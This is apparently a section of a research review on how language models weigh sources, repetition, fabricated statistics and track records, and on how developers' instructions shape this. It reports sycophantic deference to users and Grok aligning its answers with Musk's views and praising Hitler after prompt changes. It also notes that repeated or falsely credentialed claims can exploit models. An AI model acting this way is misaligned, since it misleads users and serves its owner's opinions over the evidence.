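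The researchers tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights on 7,440 pairs of tables. In one pair, a table from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives a woman's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while the other table gives 14 August 1987. Newspapers have names like "The Herald" combined with an invented town, social media users have handles such as @GrantedMortal7505, and private individuals have common American names.

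Schuster and colleagues measure a model's preference for one type of source over another as the change in the probability of that source's answer when the names are added, averaged over all the pairs. For Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, the preference for a government agency over a table marked "No source available" was 29.6 percentage points. If the model had been evenly split without the names, adding them would have raised the probability of the agency's answer to about 80%.

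All 13 models preferred claims with a source over claims without one. Overall, the models ranked government first and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users together at the bottom. Eleven models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The overall order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or drew less attention to the sources.

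This doesn't show that models would believe a government about everything, because the researchers matched the agencies to the subject. A civil registry, for example, was the source for a person's details, and a registry is a good source for a date of birth. The newspapers had no such advantage. The experiment didn't include cases where an agency has an interest in the answer, such as a ministry that denies responsibility for an accident. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that the models' ranking of sources is right, and they point out that special interests can capture institutions.

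Models also distinguished between sources of the same type. They favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models were not just reacting to a large number. Academic titles had only a weak effect. Most models slightly preferred "Prof. Evan Mason" to "Mr. Jared Baker", although research on people has found that titles make a speaker more credible. The weak effect may be sensible, since a title is weak evidence about a stranger's date of birth.

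The researchers also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. They compared these stated preferences with the models' behaviour in 195 cases (15 kinds of contrast in each of the 13 models). In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, both were significant but in opposite directions. For example, two models favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between tables, but favoured older people when asked. The models agreed with each other more in what they stated than in what they did, so a survey of stated preferences would make their behaviour look more alike than it is.

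Models rarely declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it a probability of 20% or less, even when neither table had a source and nothing in the prompt could settle the question.

### The same claim twice

If two strangers independently give the same date of birth for someone, their agreement is some evidence for it, but one stranger giving it twice adds no evidence. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models make this distinction. They set one table from a government agency against a rival claim from social media, and presented the rival claim in three ways.

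| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference (points) | Which claim the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6.2 | The government's |
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | The social media claim |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | The social media claim |

The models responded mainly to the number of tables. Two users who shared a table made little difference, but one user who appeared twice overturned the preference for the government in all 13 models. This is nearly the opposite of Goldman's standard. The models mostly preferred even a repeated table with no source to a single table with a source. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people judge a statement more accurate after seeing it again.

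Anyone who can place the same text on several pages that a search returns could exploit this. The Pravda network, which republishes one story across many sites, might benefit in this way, though this experiment used short tables and not news articles.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility, and that repetition should not influence them, helped but usually didn't restore the original order. The researchers therefore trained the small Gemma model to ignore repetition. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answers a question with no repeated table. The copy in training, the student, sees the same question with and without a repeated table, and training reduces

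loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is lowest when the student gives the teacher's original answer in both cases. The training used only newspapers and private individuals, and the test used government agencies and social media users.

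Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition with these new sources. Beforehand, repeating an unattributed claim shifted the model's preference by 45.9 points, from 29.6 in favour of the government to about 16 in favour of the repeated claim. Afterwards, repetition shifted it by only 9.6 points. The drawback was that the preference for the government over no source fell by more than a quarter, from 29.6 to 21.5. If repetition still shifted the preference in the same direction, the model favoured the government by about 12 points even when the other claim was repeated.

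The method preserves whatever preferences the teacher has, including bad ones. Schuster and colleagues tried it on one small model, and they acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked just as well in their experiment. Deletion is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording and some agreement is real, but they have not shown that their training would work there either.

### Impossible statistics

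Goldman warns that a polished performance can make an expert seem better informed than a rival. In writing, an argument that looks rigorous can have the same effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether models check the numbers in such an argument or accept it because it looks rigorous.

Six models read workplace chats in which four sources estimated the same quantity, and each model then had to give its own estimate. The chats were about a start-up's customer retention, the returns from an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. Three of the models were versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). The others were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two open models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion weights each.

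In one version of the first chat, an analyst estimates that the start-up keeps 75% of its customers. A senior colleague, a bank and a client put the figure at 45%, 48% and 45%, an average of 46%. The analyst's pull on the model is

pull = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

The pull is 0 if the model answers 46% and 1 if it answers 75%. An answer of 65% gives a pull of 19 ÷ 29, or 0.66.

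The researchers varied the analyst's message. The barest version contains only the estimate. Another adds a plausible method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts, and a third also gives a 95% confidence interval of 72–78%. In the fabricated version, the interval is 74.97–75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the margin of error should be about

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would take about 8 million accounts.

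When the other three sources disagreed with the analyst, describing a plausible method greatly increased the analyst's influence. Valid statistics increased it further, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. Technical jargon that didn't suit the task had little more effect than the estimate alone, so models don't respond to just any scholarly tone.

The 74% is an average over three topics that gave quite different results. The table shows how often each model identified the specific flaw when it saw only the analyst's claim, and the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over the six models. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25%. The shares also include chats in which other sources sided with the analyst, so they don't match the 74% exactly.

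| Topic | Flaw | Found when shown alone (%) | Share with method only (%) | With valid statistics (%) | With impossible statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Confidence interval far too narrow | 95–100 | 42 | 60 | 47 |
| Advertising returns | p-value below the possible minimum | 0–23 | 64 | 77 | 79 |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation too high for such data | 20–97 | 65 | 74 | 79 |

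On customer retention, where the flaw was easiest to see, the impossible statistics gained less than a third as much influence as valid ones. The flaw evidently led Opus to rate the analyst as less credible. When asked which source was most credible, Opus chose the analyst in 94% of trials with the method alone but in only 52% with the impossible interval.

The advertising flaw was much harder to find. The analyst compared 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 ÷ 3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. Models seldom found this error even when they had nothing else to examine, so their trust in the analysis shows a gap in their knowledge of statistics rather than a failure to use what they knew.

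Disease prevalence fits Pradhan and Goley's account best. Five of the six models usually recognised that a correlation of 0.97 was too high when they saw the claim alone, but in the chat the analyst had more influence with that figure than with the realistic 0.71.

Part of the difference may come from the task. When the models saw a claim alone, the prompt asked them to act as statistical reviewers and find problems, and they criticised every claim, including the valid ones. In the chat, someone only wanted an estimate. The researchers therefore added instructions to the chat. A general reminder to think critically had almost no effect. An instruction to check that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the pull of impossible statistics by 0.15 to 0.24 in four models, but it also reduced the pull of valid ones by 0.05 to 0.17. A checklist naming the relevant checks increased Qwen's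 trust in both kinds of statistics.

Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. The term fits Sonnet, whose trust in valid and impossible statistics fell by about the same amount after the instruction to check consistency. It fits Opus less well, since its trust fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones.

In the retention chats, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those trials. In one trial, Qwen remarked that the interval seemed almost too precise, then assumed it was correct.

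### What the models encode

To find out what information was available inside Qwen and OLMo, the researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity, training each probe on one topic and testing it on another. A probe for whether the analyst's method suited the task ranked a random pair of examples correctly 83% of the time in Qwen and 92% in OLMo, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe for whether the statistics were possible was correct only 52% and 56% of the time.

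Probes could separate valid statistics from impossible ones much better when the models read the claim by itself. But a probe trained on retention or advertising claims tended to get disease claims backwards, labelling valid ones impossible. It had probably learned to detect something narrower than invalidity, such as unusual precision. Even this signal was hard to find when the models read the claim among other messages, though a probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

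OLMo's developers released versions from several stages of post-training, so the researchers could check when the weakness appeared. Between the first stage and the last, the gap in pull between suitable methods and irrelevant jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. The weakness was therefore already present at the first stage, and later training did not remove it. Pradhan and Goley suggest that ordinary text does little to teach a model to check statistics, because published ones are nearly always consistent, whereas the vocabulary of a sound method is a useful sign of quality.

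The chats also tested Goldman's advice about interests. Disclosing a possible conflict of interest changed the analyst's pull by an average of 0.02, compared with 0.45 for adding a method and statistics. Presenting the colleague as senior rather than as a peer made no measurable difference. The result on conflicts of interest is weak, however, because many of the disclosures were indirect. In one, the analyst mentioned having built the same model when first proposing the investment, which could suggest experience as easily as bias.

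### Sources with a stated record

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models a source's track record, the evidence that Goldman rates most highly. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice exam questions that each model could already answer correctly. They then added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer and stated what percentage of previous questions the claim's source had got right. The higher the percentage, the more often the models switched to the wrong answer.

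Switching can be correct. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 90% to the right answer and 5% to a particular wrong one. A source that is right 80% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly, picks that wrong answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of that answer rises to about 65%, and the model should switch to it. If the source is right only half the time, the probability rises to about 32%, and the model should keep its original answer. The experiment shows that models adjust to a source's record in the right direction, but it does not show whether they adjust by the right amount.

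Apparent experts and reference works also moved the models far more than the user's opinion did. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source. The models deferred to users' false beliefs about as often when told in the prompt that only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues therefore see this deference, which researchers call sycophancy, mainly as giving too much weight to weak evidence. Researchers often explain it instead as an attempt to please.

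Models largely took claims about a source on trust. They were especially likely to follow an answer returned by a lookup tool, but most shifted toward the answer nearly as much when the user only said that the tool had returned it. A false record of a source's accuracy might be equally persuasive.

Models that resist users may also resist good evidence. In a further test, the model had previously got half the questions wrong, and the added claim gave the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 rejected many corrections it should have accepted, though it would look much better on a test of sycophancy alone. Instructions to defer less to the user lowered both rates.

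Deference to users and responsiveness to reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers zeroed 1,000 weights that supported deference to users. The models also became less responsive to reliable sources, though their general abilities barely changed. A developer who trains a model to defer less to users therefore needs to check that it still accepts corrections.

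### Does a record carry over to another subject?

Credentials and track records are usually good evidence only within a particular field. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* tested where six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, draw the boundary between natural and spiritual subjects.

One experiment showed language models vague New Age statements attributed to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had rated the statements as more credible from the physicist (4.34 on a scale from 1 to 7) than from the spiritual leader (3.69), but the models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When the New Age terms were replaced with words from physics, such as "entropy", most models switched to the physicist. It is generally reasonable to trust speakers more on their own subject, but all of these statements were meaningless, so neither speaker deserved much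 credence. The experiment also used only two statements of each kind.

The main experiment takes place in an invented village, where two men forecast the level of the river each week. The prompt includes a log of 20 weeks, in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. One of them then explains a local event, for example by blaming a recurring summer fever on the goat pens or on spirits from the burial ground. The model rates how likely the explanation is to be true, from 0 to 100. The table shows how much higher the rating was when the better forecaster gave the explanation.

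| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Five models gave weight to a forecaster's record when judging claims about natural causes, but hardly any when judging claims about spiritual ones. The models rated the spiritual claims between 0 and 7 when nobody endorsed them, but Bayes' rule suggests that this low starting point doesn't fully explain the difference. If the forecasting record counted in full, a claim that started at 5% would rise to about 32% on the better forecaster's word and stay at 5% on the other's. If a model started at zero, as Qwen did, its rating would stay there whatever the record.

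A second version of the experiment supports this reading. It cast each model as a lifelong resident of a village where spirits exist, which raised the ratings of the spiritual claims to between 26 and 63. Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 still gave the record much less weight for spiritual causes than for natural ones. The gap was smaller in DeepSeek and disappeared in Qwen. Playing a villager may have changed the answers in other ways, and most of the models answered each prompt only once.

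It is less clear that the record should have counted on questions about natural causes, since being able to predict a river doesn't show any knowledge of fevers. Llama used the record almost only for new forecasts, which was arguably the most careful approach of the six, though a person who is careful about rivers may be careful about other things too.

How the forecaster explained his success also mattered. In one version he read a marked post in the water, and in another he heard from a river spirit, but his log of results was the same in both. Crediting the spirit reduced the value of his record for natural causes by 5 to 18 points, depending on the model, and barely changed his standing on spiritual ones. Goldman's layperson would have some reason to react this way, because a method that makes no sense suggests luck. But 18 correct forecasts out of 20 would happen by chance only about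 once in 5,000 attempts, so the log should still have counted for a lot.

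## Whether models use what they know about reliability

In the river village, a model could read each forecaster's record in the prompt. To judge a real news site, it usually has to rely on what it learned in training. Models can recall some of this knowledge. When asked to rate the reliability of news sites, they agree moderately with experts. In July 2026, Ashkinaze and colleagues released Learn2Discern, a benchmark that tests whether models use this knowledge when a site contradicts them.

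### The same question, asked twice

The researchers ran nearly 670,000 trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. They chose 132 news sites, with 22 for each combination of high or low reliability and high, medium or low popularity. They measured reliability with Lin and colleagues' combined expert scores, and popularity with PageRank, which scores a site by the links to it. All 4,248 questions have numerical answers. Some come from existing trivia tests and real web searches. The researchers wrote others from survey and World Bank data, because models are unlikely to have memorised facts such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973.

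The model first gives its own answer. The researchers then multiply the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3, tell the model that a named site gave the result, and ask again. Suppose the true answer is 50 and the model says 40. A site claims 100, and the model changes its answer to 70, so the update is 30. The improvement score measures how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer was:

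improvement = |40 − 50| − |100 − 50| = −40

The score is negative because the claim is further from the truth. By moving towards it, the model doubled its error from 10 to 20.

Ashkinaze and colleagues set three standards. A model should update more for reliable sites (source discernment), update more for claims with high improvement scores (truth discernment), and keep a correct answer when a site contradicts it. They surveyed 299 American chatbot users, and large majorities endorsed all three. For source discernment, they counted only 144 responses because they corrected the example after the first round. About 96% of those users agreed with the standard, and 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if it broke it. Few people would object to a principle worded like this, so the survey is better evidence of what users say they want than of whether they would notice a chatbot falling short.

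### Popularity counted for more than reliability

The size of the updates had a correlation of only 0.03 with the reliability of the sites and 0.07 with their popularity. With this many trials, the difference between the two correlations is probably not due to chance, and Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models learn popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness. But popularity accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in the ranking of updates and reliability for about 0.1% (the squares of the correlations), so the models relied very little on either.

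The result fits the preference for newspapers with larger circulations that Schuster and colleagues found. Links are an imperfect measure of popularity, though. People may link more often to sites they respect, so some of the 0.07 could reflect reputation.

Newer models became better at judging claims but not at judging sources.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept (%) |
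|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92 |

Larger models also tended to be better at judging claims, but not at judging sources. The exceptions were the larger of two Qwen models, which was worse at judging claims, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were better at judging sources than their smaller versions, although both scored only 0.06. The researchers' explanation is that a model can use general reasoning to check a claim against what it knows, but judging a site takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

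Zero is not quite the chance level for truth discernment. When a model's first answer is nearly right, the least accurate claims are also the farthest from that answer. A model that moved halfway towards every claim would then update most on the worst ones and score below zero. GPT-5's score of 0.22 may therefore be more impressive than it looks.

### How much the 0.03 can show

Raw updates are in different units for different questions. A change of 2 is large for a spider's legs and negligible for a country's population, so the ranking of updates depends mostly on the questions. Suppose a model moved twice as far for sites in the reliable half as for the rest, and its updates otherwise typically varied between questions by a factor of 20. The correlation would still be only about 0.1.

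The benchmark's matched measure avoids this problem. It records how often the more reliable of two sites produced the larger update on the same question. A model that ignored reliability would score 0.50, and all 13 models scored 0.51 or 0.52. The units alone therefore don't explain the low correlation.

However, a tie counts as half a win, and ties were probably common. Two sites tie if the model adopts the claim from both or from neither, and the models kept their first answer in 48% of all trials. If 80% of pairs were ties, a score of 0.52 would mean that the more reliable site won 60% of the rest. The measure also includes pairs of sites with almost equal scores, which give a model little reason to prefer one. It shows that reliability rarely changed the result, but the models could still have moderately preferred the more reliable site in cases where they could be persuaded.

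The researchers assigned claims to sites at random, so the reliable sites were wrong as often as the unreliable ones. A model that trusted the reliable sites more would not have given better answers in this test. Trusting them more would still have been sensible, because reliable sites do deserve more trust elsewhere and the model couldn't know that the claims had been assigned at random. But the benchmark can't measure how many errors models would avoid if they judged sources better.

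Many of the claims were also wildly wrong. A model that is confident a spider has eight legs should not change its answer when a news site claims 24, whether or not the site is reliable. Source discernment can only appear on questions where the model is uncertain, but the averages also include the questions where it is confident.

Another objection is that the model sees only an assertion that a site said something, and might reasonably discount it as hearsay. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) provides some evidence that wording matters. Models estimated the probability of a statement about an everyday scene before and after reading new information, which moved their estimates by 16 to 29 points in the expected direction. In 13 of 15 configurations, including ones with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the estimates moved 2 to 9 points less when the information was introduced with "Someone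 said that" than when it was presented as something the model had learned.

If models discounted hearsay in general, they would update less on claims from good and bad sites alike, which would not necessarily hide the difference between them. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. In one version, they told the model that it had searched the web and verified that the site gave this answer. In another, they presented the claim as a search result. Source discernment stayed between 0.00 and 0.04, with no significant change from the original wording. The margin of error was about 0.04 either way, so the test rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also covered only two small models, neither of which read a full article.

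### Misjudging a site and ignoring one's own judgement

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models misjudge how reliable sites are, or judge this well but fail to use those judgements. Their prompt told the model to rate the site's reliability from 0 to 1, then update more for reliable sites and less for unreliable ones.

The models' ratings correlated with the expert scores at 0.41, so misjudgement was part of the problem. With this prompt, the correlation between updates and the expert scores rose to 0.089, but updates correlated much more strongly with the models' own ratings, at 0.46. The researchers conclude that models misjudge sites and, because 0.46 is far below 1, that they also fail to apply the judgements they have.

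Both halves of that conclusion are less certain than they look from the numbers. Even a model that applied its ratings perfectly would not show a correlation of 1, because it would still make larger updates on questions with larger numbers and none where it was sure of its answer. The 0.46 could also be too high. The prompt gave the site's claim before it asked for the rating, so a model might have rated the site lower because it found the claim absurd. The rating would then match the update without having caused it. If the ratings reflected only the site, and the expert scores affected updates only through the ratings, the correlation between updates and expert scores should have been roughly 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. It was less than half of that. A better test would collect the ratings in a separate conversation, before the model saw any claim.

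The clearest evidence that models don't use all they know is that reminding them to consider reliability helped, even though the reminder gave them no new information about the sites. The headline figures may slightly overstate how well models do without a reminder, because the margins of error imply that each model's score pools all five prompts in the study, including two that told the model to consider reliability.

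The other prompts had mixed results. Asking a model to reason step by step improved two measures of how it handled true and false claims. Asking it whether its first answer had been correct made it keep more correct answers. A prompt that described the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment, but it also made models change their answers too much, abandon more correct ones and become worse at telling good claims from bad. A developer who measured only source discernment would have missed these problems.

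### Why a name can settle a choice without changing an answer

These near-zero effects seem to conflict with the strong preferences that Khan et al. and Schuster et al. found. The results probably differ because a model choosing between two matched articles, or two tables about an invented person, has no answer of its own, so the source's name can determine its choice.

Suppose again that one source asserts true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with 0.1, and a weaker source with 0.6 and 0.4. If they independently make conflicting claims that were equally plausible beforehand, and exactly one claim is true, the odds in favour of the better source are

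(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6) = 6

or 86%. A model that must choose will pick the better source every time. Now suppose that the model already has an answer it considers 95% likely, and that a single source makes a rival claim it considers 1% likely. Even the better source would raise the rival claim only to about 8%. The model should keep its answer whichever source makes the claim, so both updates are zero, although its opinion of the two sources is the same as before.

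Seeing two sources together may also prompt a comparison that a model doesn't make when it sees only one. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give a model claims about invented subjects one at a time, then show it the same claims in conflicting pairs.

Confidence can't explain everything, because the models that Shapira and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers for a single source, and did so more often when the prompt included a better record for that source. Information about reliability may have more influence when it is written in the prompt than when a model has to recall it from a site's name.

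### Later models with the record in front of them

The closest later test of the gap between knowing and using comes from Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*. They gave 13 models scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about where something is, and stated how often each observer's past reports had proved correct. In one prompt the model had to identify the observer with the better record. In a separate one it had to choose which report to support. The researchers then swapped the two records and left everything else the same:

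swap effect = P(chooses B | B has the better record) − P(chooses B | A has the better record)

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the records scores 0.

| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Swap effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
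| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

This is stronger evidence of a gap than the 0.46, because all six models could identify the better record almost perfectly. It also shows that a forced choice doesn't guarantee a source effect. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the records, although it did weigh other evidence, and its choices shifted by 70 points depending on whether reports rested on independent evidence.

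Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters received the evidence in a structured record. Adding an explicit rule for weighing that evidence raised the swap effect by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore think a prompt can change the gap.

Models also differ in how much a source's record affects them when there is only one source. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added that a source with a given success rate had chosen a particular wrong option. When the stated rate rose from 20% to 90%, the share of questions on which Gemma 4 adopted the wrong option rose from 1% to 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share rose from 3% to 20%. GPT-5.4 barely changed (7% to 10%). Qwen3-32B adopted the wrong option about a quarter of the time at either rate, so it was easy to sway regardless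 of the source's record.

GPT-5.4 followed "a subject expert" 17% of the time, more often than it followed a source that was right 90% of the time. The models had to answer with only a letter and without extended reasoning, so they may do better when they can think first. Both studies also put the sources' records in the prompt, so GPT-6 Sol's perfect score doesn't show that it would use what it knows about 132 real news sites.

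### Training a model to use a source's record

Training meant to stop models giving in to users could widen the gap. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, point out that such training often rewards a model for resisting pressure that comes without reasons and for accepting testimony that comes with them, regardless of whether the source is reliable. They trained a small Qwen model this way and varied the weight on accepting testimony. At the lowest weight, the model never accepted a reliable source's correction, and in 85% of cases it rejected a source no more reliable than a coin toss. At the highest weight, it accepted 97% of the reliable source's corrections and never rejected the unreliable one. Before training, it had accepted 67% of the reliable source's corrections and rejected the unreliable source 52% of the time, so it had been partly able to tell the two apart.

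They then trained the model on examples where the right response depended on the source's stated reliability. The model has clues that make answer A correct with probability p. A source that is right with probability r says the answer is B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on B become

((1 − p) ÷ p) × (r ÷ (1 − r))

which is greater than 1 only when r is greater than p. A model that is 80% sure of A should therefore keep it against a source that is right 75% of the time, and give it up for one that is right 90% of the time.

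After training, the model made the right decision 84% of the time, up from 64%. It accepted only more reliable sources when it was more confident in its own answer, although its threshold was about 0.1 too high. It also became better at rejecting a senior expert with a poor record. The training had to use pairs of responses in which one was better than the other, because training the model only to imitate correct responses did not work.

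The trained model still relied on the reliability figure the source gave for itself, even when a separate audit in the prompt contradicted it. A dishonest source could exploit this by claiming a better record than it had.

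## What developers and governments now tell models about sources

Developers can change how a model treats sources by writing instructions as well as by training it on examples. The instructions can go in a document that guides training or in a system prompt, the text that software places before a user's first message. A system prompt takes effect immediately but doesn't change the model's weights, so it acts on top of whatever source prior the model already has. The US government has also started to set conditions on the models it buys.

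### General rules from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and much of it concerns whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for cases where OpenAI, the developer of an app and the person using it want different things. OpenAI has the highest priority and the user the lowest, but OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that developers and users can override most of the guidelines.

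The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a part called "Seek the truth together". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two rules that matter for disputed questions: "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Users can change both defaults, for example by asking for a speech that argues one side.

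The titles of these rules are about viewpoints and don't mention any specific sources. Two models could both take an objective tone about a disputed election while one relies on the state's election office and the other on a partisan blog. Developers can be more specific, and they rank above users. For example, a company could build a medical app on an OpenAI model and tell it to cite only certain journals.

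Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dates from January 2026 and describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model. Anthropic uses the document at various stages of training, and *Claude's new constitution*, also by Anthropic, adds that Claude uses the constitution to write synthetic training data. The constitution can therefore affect the model's weights.

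Askell and colleagues ask Claude to be calibrated, meaning its confidence should match the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also want Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Under these rules, a health ministry's statement is evidence but doesn't settle a question. Following them is more demanding than using a fixed ranking with governments at the top, because Claude has to judge the evidence each time.

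Anthropic wants Claude to be fair and trustworthy on political questions, and to be seen that way by people across the spectrum. It says Claude should stay factually accurate, give balanced information, and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On a separate page about political even-handedness, Anthropic adds that Claude should be able to describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise.

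These aims can conflict over sources. In the American data that Neves and colleagues used, Republicans tended to have less trust in the outlets that experts rated as more factual. An answer that cites those outlets might be accurate and still look unfair to many Republicans. The rule about consensus is also hard to apply, because Claude first has to decide who counts as an expert and which experts reached their opinions independently. Goldman's layperson struggles with the same questions.

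A passage in Claude's constitution lists topics on which Anthropic might give Claude more detailed guidelines, including how to "evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability". The passage names no outlets. Anthropic may publish such guidelines or use them mainly in training without publishing them widely, so readers of the constitution can't tell whether Claude has learned a ranking of outlets from the company. Anthropic told the Free Beacon that it does not train on NewsGuard's data, which rules out one possible ranking.

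Models that share a constitution can also behave very differently. Anthropic wrote its constitution for all its mainline models, but Shapira and colleagues found that Sonnet 5 accepted a credible source's corrections far more often than Opus 5 did. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match its ideals.

### Grok's instructions about the media

xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded, gave its chatbot Grok much more pointed instructions. In February 2025 users reported that its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The later changes are easier to follow because xAI made its prompts public.

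By May, the prompt for the version of Grok that answers questions on X, Musk's social network, included the lines "You are extremely skeptical" and "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", according to a Verge article that Techyes republished. That month, an employee added an unapproved warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public.

In early July xAI gave Grok a new instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", along with one not to shy away from "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated (Fortune, 2025). Grok then praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

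According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI told Grok on 11 July to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Four days later, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. The article also reports that Grok's answers moved to the right. On 8 July, for example, Grok answered that there were potentially infinite genders. By 11 July, it answered that there were two and called the idea of infinite genders "subjective fluff".

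A few sentences in a prompt can evidently change a chatbot's political answers within days. It is much less clear how much the sentences about the media contributed, because xAI changed several instructions at once, and the one about political incorrectness could have shifted the answers by itself. Khan and colleagues found that telling models to disregard their preconceptions about outlets made little difference. The reports on Grok describe the opinions it expressed, not which outlets it cited before and after each change, so they can't show whether its choice of sources also changed.

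Taken literally, the early July wording covers only opinions in the media, not factual reports. A model that applied it more broadly would trust both good and bad outlets less. For example, reports from two sources might multiply the odds on a claim by 9 and by 1.5. If the model responded to the instruction by halving what every report adds to the log odds, the multipliers would become their square roots, 3 and about 1.2. For a claim that started at 50%, the effect would be as follows.

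| Source | Probability after its report, before the instruction (%) | After the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Better source | 90 | 75 |
| Weaker source | 60 | 55 |

The better source loses 15 points and the weaker one loses 5, so the gap between them shrinks by a third. Blanket scepticism makes the model worse at telling stronger sources from weaker ones, even if it trusted the media too much overall before.

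Grok 4, which xAI released that July, also had a preference that was not in its published prompt. The prompt told Grok to look for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics, but its logs showed searches for Elon Musk's views when users asked about abortion or the First Amendment. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* quotes the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration" from its reasoning on another question. Grok did not look him up when asked about the best type of mango.

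According to xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Grok searched for what the company or Musk had said when a user asked what it thought. By xAI's account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it tried to align itself with the company or Musk. If that is right, Grok's preference for Musk's views had nothing to do with his accuracy. xAI responded by adding a line that required answers to come from Grok's own independent analysis, and it published the change on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

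xAI explained another failure by what Grok found in a search. When users asked for its surname, Grok didn't have one, so it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about "MechaHitler". This is a data void of the kind that Alyukov and colleagues describe, since no reputable outlet had a reason to write about Grok's surname. A rule about how far to trust the mainstream media can't help when the mainstream media have published nothing on the question.

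### Chatbots with and without a list of approved sites

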